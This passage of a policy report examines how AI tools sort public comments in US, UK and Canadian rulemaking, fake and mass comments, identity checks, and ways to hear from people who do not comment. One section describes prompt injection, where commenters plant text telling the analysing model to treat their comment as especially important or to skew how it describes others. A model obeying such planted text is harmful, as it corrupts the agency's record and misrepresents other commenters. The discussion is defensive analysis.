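The payroll company's point, that small numbers make the test unreliable, could be lost at several of these steps. In step 3, the tool might merge it into "burden on small businesses", which turns a point about statistics into a complaint about cost. In step 4, an official might delete it, since reviewers in the British trials removed some themes for being too specific. If it isn't on the approved list, there is no label for it in step 5. If it survives, it will be at the bottom of a table with one comment listed beside it.

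The random sample in step 4 is unlikely to include it. The British department's guidance gives an example of 5,000 responses with 15 themes, each appearing in at least 5 percent of them. Reading 120 responses is enough to be about 95 percent confident of seeing every theme, but the chance that those 120 include one particular comment is only 2.4 percent. Even if ten companies had made the same argument, the sample would include at least one of their comments about a fifth of the time.

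Some comments may never reach the model in readable form. Spangher and colleagues could extract usable text from only about 71 percent of the comments in *DOCKET*, partly because software could not read some of the PDFs. For the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes much of the federal government's technical guidance on AI, the figure was 43 percent. An agency should do better than outside researchers because it has its own files, but any attachments it still can't read could contain important detail, since organisations often put their most detailed work there.

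### How closely do the tools match human readers?

Most evaluations report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that a human reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found. If the reviewer labels a comment "cost" and "small firms" and the tool picks only "cost", precision is 100 percent and recall is 50 percent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.67 in this example and 1 for a perfect match.

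| Tool and consultation | Did people see the tool's labels first? | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CAT, 11 questions, mostly from research surveys | No | 0.75 |
| CAT, seven questions from live government exercises | Yes | 0.93 |
| Consult, cosmetic procedures in Scotland | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, UK disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |

The Scottish figure comes from Makinson and colleagues (2025), and the last row comes from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The two CAT tests used different material, so the gap between them may have several causes, probably including people's tendency to accept a suggested answer when they see one.

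The blind test, which the Department for Transport also used to check how well CAT found themes, is more informative. CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified, or 75 percent, though this ranged from 57 to 85 percent depending on the question. Only half of CAT's own themes matched a human one. The rest could be points the people had missed, points they thought too minor to list, or themes CAT made up. We can't tell which from the evaluation, because another language model did the matching.

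Consult's largest test covered a 2025 consultation on disability benefits. In the main phase, reviewers checked 70,738 responses and left Consult's labels unchanged for 73 percent of them. In an earlier phase, pairs of reviewers checked another 17,000 and gave identical labels 65 percent of the time. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult performs at least as well as a human process.

The design favours Consult, however, because the reviewers all started from its labels. If two reviewers each correct a different label, each differs from Consult by one label, but they differ from each other by two. Consult will therefore tend to look closer to the reviewers than they are to each other, unless they make the same corrections. Reviewers seem to have done that more often with replies from a campaign website, where they agreed with each other slightly more (0.48) than with Consult (0.46 and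 0.42). Consult's score on these replies rose to 0.86 in a second round, and the evaluation doesn't explain why.

CAT's blind test offers a fairer comparison. It used Cohen's kappa and a related measure, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. CAT scored 0.56 against people, who scored 0.52 against each other, but nearly all of those people were online workers. On the one blind question where two of the department's own researchers had independently coded the same responses, the researchers scored 0.77 with each other and CAT scored 0.60. That comparison used only 50 responses, but it suggests that CAT's advantage may depend on whom it is compared with.

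### Do the tools make more mistakes with some people's comments?

The published tests found little sign that the tools were less accurate for some groups of people than for others. Reviewers changed Consult's labels for 27.0 percent of responses from people who said they had a disability or health condition, and 27.6 percent of responses from people who said they did not. The Department for Transport compared CAT's accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and first language, and found no differences large enough to matter. Accuracy was very slightly lower for people whose main language was not English, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

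These people had all signed up to an online research site, so they could probably write English and use a computer fairly well. Only seven had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or older. The test also covered only how well CAT sorted comments into a list of themes that people had already written. It would not have detected whether CAT was worse at noticing arguments in broken English when it drew up the list itself.

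### How much time do they save?

Horton (2025) reports that Consult grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, which is less than two seconds per response, so they can't have read every response.

The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 percent of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation, which it defines as about 15,000 responses. Across all its consultations, that could save £1.5 million to £4 million a year. The department says CAT has already saved about 15,000 hours, but that assumes staff would otherwise have analysed every response thoroughly. In some government consultations with very large numbers of responses, staff analyse only a sample, so part of the benefit may be more complete analysis rather than savings.

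### Why a high score can hide the comment that matters

If a tool completely misses one comment in a docket of 10,000, its average F1 score falls by at most 0.0001. The published scores have only two or three decimal places, too few to show the difference. But a US agency might have to answer that comment to keep its rule from failing in court.

Simple agreement rates are even less informative. CAT and the human reviewers agreed on 98 percent of labels in the live tests, but mostly they agreed that a theme was absent. If a comment mentions only one of 20 themes on a list, a program that never assigns any label will still agree with a human reader on the other 19.

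Consult's evaluation shows how officials can miss new arguments. Reviewers could mark a response "none of the above" when it made a real point that no listed theme covered, and they did so for 4.5 percent of responses, about 3,200. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as a sign that the list missed no common themes. But Consult could not choose that option, so in ordinary use nothing would have flagged those responses for an official to read. The test of whether Consult ranked the themes correctly also excluded any theme found in fewer than 5 percent of responses.

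Those choices make sense in Britain, where officials don't have to answer each serious point, but they make the results a poor guide to how Consult would perform in US rulemaking.

CAT's golden insights are the feature closest to what a US agency needs. The British department reports that CAT found 90 percent of them, but it measured this against a list that officials had approved after seeing CAT's suggestions and a sample of responses. In a consultation on booking driving tests, which had about 25,600 responses per question, officials added no golden insights of their own. Even a sample of 500 would have covered only 2 percent of the responses, so officials had little chance of finding any insights CAT had missed. A better test would use a docket where specialists had read every comment and listed the points that needed an answer, then check how many of those points the tool found.

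Spangher and colleagues did something similar with the FCC's net neutrality docket, using Handan-Nader's records of which comments the agency had cited. Their software found 88 percent of about 1,200 links between comments and the FCC's responses. Some of the links it missed were weak citations. The software was also matching comments to replies that already existed, which is easier than spotting a comment that needs a reply. Missing even a few percent of significant comments could be a serious problem for an agency.

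### What Canada's summary left out

Canada's consultation on its AI strategy drew more than 11,300 participants, who gave 64,600 answers to 26 questions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada used Cohere Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash to read the answers, according to its report *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). The ministry says that people checked and refined the results, and that the process was months faster than traditional methods.

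The summary gives almost no figures for how many people held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that the ministry required its system to sort at least 90 percent of answers correctly, but that the ministry did not explain how it measured this. A 90 percent success rate would leave up to about 6,500 answers in the wrong category. BetaKit ran its own keyword search and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and about harms in 34.6 percent. The search was crude because someone who wrote that privacy fears are overblown would count as mentioning a harm.

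The ministry also used the models to summarise 32 reports from its expert task force. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) compares the summary with those reports and finds that it left out important disagreements. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian companies. The summary presented trust and safety as a goal that everyone shared. Geist relied partly on ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the reports, so the comparison was partly between one AI summary and another.

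It's also hard to know whether the models or the officials toned down the comments. Governments wrote bland summaries long before language models. Attard-Frost reports in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that the ministry said it had paraphrased some of the models' text and used some of it directly, but the ministry did not mark which parts. If it had, readers could have compared the models' drafts with the final version.

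### Can a model weigh the arguments?

Recommending changes to a rule is a harder job for a model than sorting comments. In *AI-Generated Regulation*, Raso (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a proposed US rule on refunds for delayed luggage and the comments on it, then asked it to write the final rule. Airlines sent 14 of the roughly 29 comments, and consumer groups sent four.

The Department of Transportation's real rule required a refund if a bag on a domestic flight was more than 12 hours late. Claude's draft gave airlines 18 hours, and its other important changes to the proposal also favoured them. When Raso supplied only four comments, two from each side, the new draft went back to 12 hours. Raso concludes that the model may have responded more to the number of comments on each side than to the strength of their arguments.

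The shorter set also left out some of the airlines' evidence, so the number of comments may not fully explain the result. Raso also reports only one draft from each set. Much stronger models are now available, but the test is worth repeating because a model that treats comments as votes would reward mass comment campaigns, which the law does not. Claude did better at summarising, and Raso thinks summaries could help staff avoid overlooking points.

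### People miss things too

Human readers are not a very reliable standard for judging language models. Two reviewers of the disability consultation disagreed on about a third of responses, even when they started from the same labels. British transport officials usually draw up their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses, so an unusual point in the 3,000th response may not fit any of them. Readers also get tired, and EPA contractors sometimes match a comment to the wrong part of a rule.

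A model processes every comment it can open and doesn't get tired, but its mistakes may be more consistent than those of human reviewers. If ten contractors split a docket evenly, one who misunderstands the payroll company's argument will affect only a tenth of the comments, whereas a model may misinterpret that argument every time it appears. CAT's voting system gives limited protection because all its votes come from Google's Gemini models, which may make the same mistakes.

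The case for using a model also depends on the size of the docket. The average air-toxics rule drew 39 comments, which a specialist can read without a model. A model could still help find points that the specialist missed.

### Does a person have to read the comment?

The APA requires an agency to consider "the relevant matter presented", but it doesn't say who must read the comments. If the preamble fails to answer a significant comment, the rule is open to legal challenge whether a contractor or a model missed it. It is harder to judge whether an agency has met the requirement when a model reads the comments and drafts good answers, and officials approve the answers without looking at the comments.

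Skerry quotes Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, which argues that the APA and court decisions can plausibly be read to require "substantive human involvement". Skerry also quotes Tara Aida, who points out that the law treats "the written word as a proxy for intellectual engagement". A detailed reply used to be decent evidence that somebody had thought about the comment, because writing one required it. A language model can produce the same reply when nobody has thought about the comment.

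An agency could respond that officials have never had to read everything themselves. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court said that the official who decides must consider the evidence but may have subordinates sift and analyse it. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that courts should not question officials about how they reached a decision. These cases predate the APA and involved formal hearings, but they suggest that a judge would be reluctant to ask who read which comments.

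It is unclear whether a model can count as a subordinate. A judge might care that officials can ask a contractor to explain a choice, whereas a computing expert quoted by Lee says it generally isn't possible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Using a model to sort comments is probably safe if staff then read the ones that raise serious points. An agency takes a much bigger risk if it lets a model both decide which comments are significant and write the answers. British judges could face a similar question, since they require officials to consider responses conscientiously.

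### What should agencies disclose?

Commenters can't challenge how an agency used a model if they don't know it used one. US courts have long required agencies to reveal the important facts and data behind a proposed rule, and to explain the assumptions in any computer model they rely on. Ascher argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that these duties may also cover AI, though he accepts that they may not cover every use.

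Ascher suggests that people put the question in a comment, because the agency would then probably have to give a reasoned reply. His organisation, Governing for Impact, did this with a proposed rule on federal employment. It asked which product the agency had used, what prompts staff had given it, what the product had produced and how staff had checked the results. But an agency analyses most comments after the deadline for sending them, so a commenter can ask what the agency plans to do but may not find out what it did until the final rule appears.

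Congress already requires agencies to publish lists of their AI uses. The payroll company can learn from a list that the Department of Labor has a comment-sorting tool, but not whether the department used it on the hiring rule or how the tool labelled the company's letter.

The UK discloses more: it has published Consult's code, several evaluations and an official transparency record, *Consult*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK government says officials will always review both the themes and the sorting, but the transport department makes a formal check of CAT's sorting optional. Canada named its models but did not publish its prompts. It also released the answers and expert reports, without which BetaKit and Geist could not have checked the summary.

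### Comments written to steer the model

Publishing prompts could help someone write a comment that manipulates the tool. A comment can contain text aimed at the model, such as an instruction to treat the comment as especially important. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The Department for Transport was testing CAT in 2025 with staged attacks, in which malicious responses try to influence the analysis. It has not said how well CAT did. Some of the tool's ordinary features should help, since CAT can flag irrelevant or incoherent responses and officials approve the list of themes before the sorting begins. CAT then checks each response individually, so planted text should mostly affect the labels on its own comment. The step before sorting is probably more exposed, because the model reads comments in batches and an instruction in one comment could change how it describes the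 others. Shuffling the batches reduces that risk, but officials who read 120 comments out of 5,000 would probably not see the planted one.

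## How can an agency keep its record honest without shutting people out?

An agency can check commenters when they file, restrict how organisations file on their behalf, mark or remove suspect comments later, or leave prosecutors to punish people who fake comments. Agencies have published very little on how well these measures work. The best available test of each measure is which known cases it would have stopped and which honest people it would have kept out.

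### Checks when someone files

The lightest check is a CAPTCHA. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Regulations.gov, added one when it rebuilt the site in February 2021, and said that only "real people" could now get in. People can still comment anonymously, because the test doesn't identify them. A CAPTCHA would hinder a simple bot like the one Weiss built, but it wouldn't stop a canvasser from typing in the name of a resident he has just met. AI agents that can operate a web browser can probably get past many CAPTCHAs. The test takes most commenters a few seconds, but it can be a serious obstacle for someone who is blind.

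Email confirmation, which New Mexico introduced after the Project Jupiter complaints, is better at catching stolen names. Suppose a campaign files 30,000 letters using real people's names and email addresses. If only one recipient in 200 complains about the confirmation message, the agency gets 150 complaints, enough to start an investigation. But the campaign can avoid these complaints by making up the email addresses.

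An agency could go further and hold each comment until someone clicks a link emailed to the address given. That would block comments from addresses that don't exist, but anyone who owns a web domain can create thousands of working addresses and have software click every link. Holding comments also harms honest people more. If the email lands in a spam folder on the last day of the comment period, a genuine comment is lost and its author may never know.

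Asking for an official login or a photo of an identity card would stop most false names, but it would not stop people from signing a letter in return for a gift card. It would also burden honest commenters much more than the other two checks. Some people have no suitable document, and others won't give one to a government that might fire or deport them. The agency would also hold a file linking identity papers to political opinions, which hackers might want.

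ACUS is less strict. In 2021 it recommended that agencies with their own comment sites consider reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots, or something similar. ACUS notes that the software on Regulations.gov differs from technology that makes commenters prove who they are.

### Rules for organised campaigns

Until August 2025, organisations could send their supporters' comments to Regulations.gov in bulk through a tool called the POST API. To get access, an organisation had to give GSA its address, phone number and tax ID so that GSA could check that it existed. It also had to certify that it had gathered the comments lawfully and that, to the best of its knowledge, they came from real people. GSA could cut off anyone who broke the terms.

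The tool's hourly limit on requests only loosely limited comments, because one request could carry a file containing several people's comments. The certificate was also weak, because an organisation that ignores warning signs, as the organisers of the FCC campaign did, can easily make a promise "to the best of its knowledge". The registration was more useful, because it let GSA know which organisation had sent each batch.

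GSA disabled the tool on 8 August 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). People could still comment on the website itself. Katie Tracy of Public Citizen told Common Dreams that the Trump administration clearly did not want the public weighing in on its plans to deregulate.

Campaigns have since found a slower way to submit comments. Frontanes (2026), in *Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available*, describes how it works in EveryAction, a product that many advocacy groups use. A supporter presses a button to copy the group's text, follows a link to Regulations.gov, pastes the text and submits it herself.

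Requiring somebody to go through the website for every letter makes it harder to file comments in the names of people who never agreed. Some honest supporters will also give up at each extra step, probably more of those commenting on a phone or unsure of their English. The agency also no longer has the registration details, so it has to guess from the wording who organised the letters. Nobody seems to have compared the number of false comments before and after the change, so it is hard to say whether the change was worth it.

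An agency can also reduce the volume by letting a campaign send one comment with many signatures, which ACUS says agencies may welcome. In the hiring example, the union could send its letter once with 30,000 names. The 1,000 members with something of their own to say could put their paragraphs in an appendix, where staff would be much more likely to read them. But a list of names is as easy to fake as a pile of letters, and the agency can't contact the signers unless the union also supplies their addresses.

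An agency could also require campaigns to disclose who organised and paid for them. Matt Klink has not said who paid for the emails to the South Coast air board, and board members might have reacted differently if they had known. Disclosure would not prevent comments under false names, and a company can hide behind a coalition with a friendly title unless the rule also requires the coalition to name its funders.

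Requiring comment campaigns to name their funders raises a legal problem. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that charities report their major donors to the state, partly because the fear of exposure could deter people from giving. A rule that applied only above a certain level of spending might be easier to defend, and it would exempt a residents' group that had only printed a few leaflets. ACUS does not ask campaigns to name their funders in any of the 17 points of its recommendation.

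### Labels and removals

ACUS asks agencies to flag comments they have identified as computer-generated, or to store them separately, and to note in the docket that they have done so. It also asks agencies to disclose when a final rule relies on such a comment, so it evidently accepts that one might be worth relying on.

These comments are hard to identify because detectors often wrongly flag human writing. An agency could ask commenters to tick a box if they used AI, but mainly honest people would tick it. The recruiter who used a model to tidy her English would do so, and staff might then take her less seriously, while a campaign that had a model write 30,000 different letters would leave the box blank. The agency would learn more by asking a campaign's organisers whether software wrote the letters and whether each signatory approved the final text.

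Labelling a comment "unverified" is less drastic than deleting it, and New Mexico's attorney general asked for this label in the Project Jupiter docket. But readers may dismiss a genuine comment that has the label and trust a fake one that doesn't, even though the agency may not have checked either. A more specific label, such as "the person named here says she did not send this", would avoid most of this confusion.

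People whose names are put on comments they didn't submit should be able to have their names taken down. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends that agencies let people report these comments, even after the deadline, and ask for them to be removed or made anonymous. This is inexpensive and directly helps the people whom fake comments hurt most, but only if they find out. The agency needs to check who is asking, or an opponent could pose as a union's lawyer and have the union's comment removed.

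Removing the name from a falsely signed comment is usually better than deleting the comment. If the comment makes a good point about the hiring test, the Department of Labor might still have to answer it. ACUS says an agency that relies on a comment it knows to be falsely attributed should keep an anonymous version in the docket.

### Who can be punished?

New York's settlements over the FCC comments were too small to worry a company with millions at stake. California passed two stricter laws in 2026, though each has a large gap.

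The first, set out in GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026), became law on 13 July. California already banned lobbyists and lobbying firms from creating a "fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor", and from writing to officials in the name of an invented person or a real person who had not consented. AB 1736 extends the ban to the companies and groups that hire them. A violation is a misdemeanour. This could make clients more careful about what their contractors do. But the California Assembly Elections Committee (2026) describes the ban on false names as covering communications to state officials, and both disputed California campaigns wrote to regional air boards. The law may therefore not apply to campaigns like these, which have caused most of the trouble.

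Governor Newsom signed the second law, SB 1159, on 30 September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), it prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency, and it applies to any such agency. That section names no penalty and doesn't cover a canvasser who types in a stranger's name by hand. CiviClick says it used no AI in the South Coast campaign. If that is true, the campaign could fall outside both new laws even if every signature was false, though older laws on fraud and impersonation might still apply.

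SB 1159 also excludes AI systems from the terms "persons" and "interested persons" in seven California laws, including those on rulemaking and public meetings. The federal APA does not settle whether AI systems qualify. People may still use AI for their own comments if they file about as much and as often as an ordinary person would.

In *SB 1159*, its June 2026 analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubts that this changes much, since no agency was treating AI systems as people. The analysis also reports two objections. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, warned that officials would have to decide, without clear criteria, which comments came from humans. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone to be an AI and leave her comment out of the record.

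The committee responded by adding the protection for people who use AI themselves, but the final law still doesn't explain how an official should tell the difference. It lets agencies use detection tools that meet the standards of an earlier state law. The committee describes that law as requiring AI developers to provide tools for checking audio, images and video, so those tools may not help with written comments.

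### What federal agencies have to do

Federal agencies are required to do very little of this. ACUS only gives advice, and it tells agencies to adapt its 17 points to the comments they receive. It also recommends that GSA provide de-duplication software for every agency. If an agency posts only one copy of a form letter, ACUS says it should include the other copies in its total and explain how people can check that theirs arrived. ACUS also asks agencies to publish their policies on all three kinds of comment and to list the specific questions they want answered.

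Randolph May supported the recommendation. According to the Free State Foundation, which he leads, he also hoped ACUS would go on to consider curbing computer-generated form letters altogether. That would be a big step, because many people who send a form letter agree with it and have no time to write their own.

In November 2024, Richard Revesz, who then led the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, published a statement on the subject. It described what his office was already doing and did not tell agencies to do anything, though people sometimes call it guidance. One agency had used a new de-duplication tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. The office was working with GSA on further checks when people file comments, and it had set up an informal group where staff from different agencies could compare methods.

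The statement no longer has much official support. President Biden asked for this work in Executive Order 14094, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025 with *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025). The statement is now on an archived website, and the White House does not appear to have replaced it. Revoking the order did not turn off any software, and the CAPTCHA on Regulations.gov is older than the order. It's unclear whether the staff group still meets.

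In March 2024, Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Comment Integrity and Management Act (H.R. 7528), which would have made some of these measures compulsory. The House passed it that May by voice vote without opposition, according to Government Executive's *House bill targets AI-generated comments in rulemaking* (2024). The bill went to the Senate but never became law.

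Higgins introduced it again in 2026 as H.R. 9643. The version put to the House oversight committee in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), would require the following:

- Agencies would check, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human being is submitting each online comment.
- They would identify mass comments where practicable and label every public copy, in a form that people and software can both read.
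- The White House budget office would issue guidance within 240 days, and each agency would adopt a policy on mass and computer-generated comments within a year.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are and how to identify them.

The bill also says it does not affect how agencies consider mass comments. Earlier versions, including the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), would have let an agency post one sample of a form letter with the number of copies beside it, but the July text drops that option.

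The committee approved an amended bill by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no later action. The vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour, according to Legis1. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time this Congress ends in January 2027.

The study of computer-generated comments would be valuable, because nobody has good figures on them. But the bill doesn't address falsely attributed comments. A canvasser who typed in residents' names would pass the check for a human being, and the label on his letters would show only that they belonged to a mass campaign, not who had organised it. The bill also wouldn't give the residents a right to have their names removed.

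### When does it matter who wrote a comment?

Stricter identity checks would deter some fraud, but also people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Suppose an engineer at a hiring-software company writes anonymously to the Department of Labor that the company's published test leaves out everyone who gave up halfway through the application, and that most of them were over fifty. She could lose her job if she signed the comment. The Department can use her point without knowing her name, because it can ask the company for the full figures.

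If she adds that she watched her manager delete those records, it matters a great deal whether she works there. ACUS makes a similar distinction when it says that a false name reduces a comment's value "especially when the commenter claims to have situational knowledge". Identity also matters when an agency counts comments, because thirty thousand letters are evidence of what union members think only if union members agreed to send them.

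The Supreme Court has treated anonymous argument and counted signatures differently. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a ban on anonymous election leaflets. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), it held that states may generally publish the names of people who sign petitions for a referendum. A reader can judge a leaflet without knowing who wrote it, but a petition is valid only if enough real voters have signed. Neither case was about comments on rules, but they suggest that a government can more easily justify asking for names when it relies on them.

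One possible compromise is for an agency to accept every comment and answer every serious argument, whoever made it, and to check identity only when it wants to use a comment as evidence of who holds a view or what happened to someone. In the hiring docket, that might work like this:

| What the comment offers | Example | What the Department checks |
|---|---|---|
| An argument | The test means little for a firm with forty applicants | Whether the reasoning is sound |
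| Data | A vendor's test results | How the vendor got them, and whether anyone can reproduce them |
| Personal experience | The same software rejected an applicant two hundred times | Whether a real applicant stands behind the account |
| Public support | 30,000 letters from union members | Whether a random sample of the members agreed to send them |

The Department could make the last two checks privately. Regulations.gov collects email addresses and phone numbers but never publishes them, and each agency decides whether to publish names.

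Sampling keeps the work manageable, but it is useful only if enough people reply. Suppose the Department writes to 400 of the union's members and 240 answer, of whom 228 say they sent the letter and 12 say they did not. Among those who answered, 95 percent of the letters are genuine. The letters from the other 160 could all be genuine or all be false, so the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 57 to 97 percent. Even with that uncertainty, most of the letters are probably genuine. The South Coast staff got far too few replies to draw even that conclusion about the comments they checked.

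### Objections to checking only some comments

This compromise requires officials to consider arguments separately from the number of comments, and they may not manage to do so. The South Coast board members would have remembered receiving 20,000 emails whatever procedure the agency followed. Journalists and legislators can also quote a total from the docket long before anyone has checked it. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing the total only with the results of the sample, but board members would still see how many emails they had received.

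The burden would also fall unevenly, because the rejected applicant would have to prove that she is a real person, while the Department would never contact a law firm that sends a legal argument. The Department can make this fairer by checking companies' data as carefully as it checks people's stories, which would take expert staff and more time than a phone call.

The compromise works worst for the engineer. Her account of the deleted records needs checking, but she could lose her job if she gives her name. A private check might be enough if she trusts the Department to keep her name secret. It would not help a federal employee who wants to comment on a rule about federal employment, because she would be giving her name to her employer. A lawyer or a union could confirm who a commenter is without naming her, but the Department would then have to trust them.

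Finally, an agency could use the checks to discredit whichever side it dislikes. In New Mexico, an official who investigated only the comments sent in bulk from a few internet addresses would mostly have been checking opponents of the data centre. An agency can guard against this by announcing, before the comment period opens, when it will check names, and by sampling both sides at random.

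## How can a consultation on AI hear from people who do not file comments?

A government that asks the public about AI may want technical facts, accounts from people the technology has affected, or a fair picture of what the public wants. Agencies often seek all three through a single open call for comments, which works well for collecting facts but very badly for measuring opinion.

If the Department of Labor wants to know whether its test of hiring software works for small firms, it needs only one person who can explain the problem. A payroll company has the figures and a reason to send them, so the department can rely on whoever chooses to comment. Learning how rejection by software affects people is harder, because many of them don't know that the rule exists or that software rejected them. A few accounts can reveal a problem without showing how common it is.

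To find out what the public wants, the Department has to hear from people who would not write in. Suppose a million people are evenly divided on whether software may reject an applicant before a person has looked at the application. If one in 1,000 opponents writes in, but only one in 10,000 supporters, the docket will hold 500 letters against and 50 in favour, or 91 percent against. If ten times as many people write in on each side, the larger total looks more convincing, but it is still 91 percent against and no more accurate.

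| What the Department wants | Method that suits it | What the method can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Technical facts | Open call, narrow questions and data requests | What most people think |
| Experience | Paid outreach, interviews and help with drafting | How common a problem is |
| Public opinion | Random-sample survey or citizens' assembly | Whether a technical claim is true |

### Facts that nobody volunteers

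Even when an agency asks for facts, an open call mostly brings in what commenters want it to know. Vendors, for example, will probably send in test results only if their software passed. The Department can show what is missing by publishing a list of the data it wants and, later, a list of what it received.

Narrow questions also help. Respondents can answer "How many applicants in each age group did your software reject last year?" with a number, whereas they are likely to answer "How does AI affect fairness in hiring?" with an essay. The NTIA asked 52 sub-questions about open models, which was too many for most people, so the Department would do better to ask vendors six questions, employers four and applicants two.

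A government can also collect facts without asking for comments. In May 2026 Governor Newsom ordered California's employment department to report twice a year on how businesses use AI in hiring and other workforce decisions, according to the Miami Herald's *Gavin Newsom orders California to plan for aid to workers* (2026). Such reports could cover employers that would not respond to a consultation.

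In *Representative Rulemaking*, Rossi and Stack (2023) propose a "representation floor" to stop an agency from overlooking who is missing. The agency would say at the start which groups it expects to hear from, and report in the final rule whether it did. If a group seemed unlikely to comment, the agency would hold a contest to choose an organisation to speak for it. The organisation might not know what people in the group think, but it would at least have the job of reading the proposal on their behalf.

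Agencies already have some ways to bring in missing groups, but Rossi and Stack find them limited. Advisory committees seldom file comments, and people with industry support hold many of the seats. Officials who act as ombudsmen mostly handle complaints. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency works out a draft with representatives of the main groups before the comment period. Most participants said the process was worth the effort, but studies suggest that the drafts tend to follow the dominant groups. Negotiated rulemaking also does not seem to have saved time or prevented lawsuits.

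### Finding people who know what went wrong

The people a rule is meant to protect can know things that its authors don't. Sally Katzen, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, gave two examples to Federal News Network. The Department of Transportation backed a system that stopped a car from starting until the driver had buckled up. Drivers had mechanics disconnect it and complained to Congress, which told the department to stop. She also cited a plan to replace lead water pipes up to the edge of each property and leave the rest to the householder. In poor areas, many householders rent. The landlord may not want to pay for new pipes and the tenant can't afford them, so the lead pipes stay in place.

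Katzen suggests that officials hold listening sessions with local organisers before they draft a rule. For the hiring rule, the Department could pay job centres and disability groups to find applicants, and pay the applicants for their time. An interviewer could write down each account, read it back and file it in the docket with the applicant's approval. The applicants would not have to read the proposal or write a letter. The main risk is that a local group will send people who agree with it, so the Department should use several groups and name them.

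Holm and Goodwin consider this kind of change more promising than helping people write like lawyers. Many states pay for experts and legal help when members of the public take part in cases before utility regulators, and a bill in Congress, the Stop Corporate Capture Act, proposed a federal Office of the Public Advocate. Holm and Goodwin think such help is worthwhile but expect it to start an arms race in which industry replies with even longer comments.

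They would rather have agencies hire staff trained in social work or community organising, and have courts hold agencies to account for ignoring people's experience. As of 2025, they knew of no explicit attempt at reforms like these. The closest example they found was the FTC's 2024 rule against non-compete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival firm. The rule's preamble began with 15 stories from public comments. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect, partly because it found that the FTC had no power to issue it, a problem the stories could not fix.

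Holm and Goodwin also want agencies to involve people before there is a proposal, and again when officials check whether companies are complying. Yackee's transport study somewhat supports starting early, though most of the people who made early contact belonged to governments, businesses or other organisations. White House guidance from 2023, issued under the executive order that President Trump has since revoked, encouraged agencies to seek out people who had not taken part before.

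### How a random draw works, and whom it misses

A survey can reach people who have no strong view, but many surveys don't start with a random sample. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 Californians about AI, drawn from YouGov's panel of people who have signed up to take surveys. It then weighted the answers by age, sex, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. If people over 65 made up 10 percent of the sample but 20 percent of the state, each would count roughly double. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as being unusually comfortable with computers.

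Surveys also record what people think before they have learned much about a subject. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only "broad indicators" of how the public may judge different proposals. A citizens' assembly tries to do better by giving a small, randomly chosen group time to question experts and asking it for recommendations.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures for each step of the draw. The centre, part of a Swiss technical university, held an assembly in November 2025 for the French-speaking part of the country:

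1. The national statistics office drew 7,000 addresses at random, and the organisers sent each person a letter.
2. Of these, 734 people filled in an online questionnaire about AI.
3. Of those, 177 said they were willing to attend for four days.
4. The organisers drew 40 of the volunteers, using a lottery that gave under-represented groups better odds.

The last step is necessary because volunteers differ from other people. Among everyone who answered the questionnaire, 44 percent had a degree, compared with 49 percent of the volunteers. In the final group, 15 of the 40 members were graduates. A graduate who volunteered had about a 17 percent chance of getting a seat, compared with about 28 percent for a non-graduate.

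The lottery draws only from people who volunteered, 2.5 percent of those invited. People without a degree who give up two weekends to discuss AI may not be much like those who turned down the invitation. People on the political right were also less likely to volunteer, and the lottery only partly corrected this.

A randomly selected assembly can miss small groups entirely. If 1 percent of the population has a particular disability, a random group of 40 people has about a two-thirds chance of including nobody with it. An assembly is therefore a poor substitute for interviews with people whom hiring software has treated badly.

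Organisers can reduce some of these problems by inviting people in person. Mehr Demokratie's *Treating all generations fairly* reports that recruiters for a European Union panel on fairness between generations knocked on doors in 150 randomly selected places. Door-knocking probably reaches some people who ignore letters and text messages, but it still misses anyone who is at work when the recruiter visits.

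### Did Taiwan's assembly change the law?

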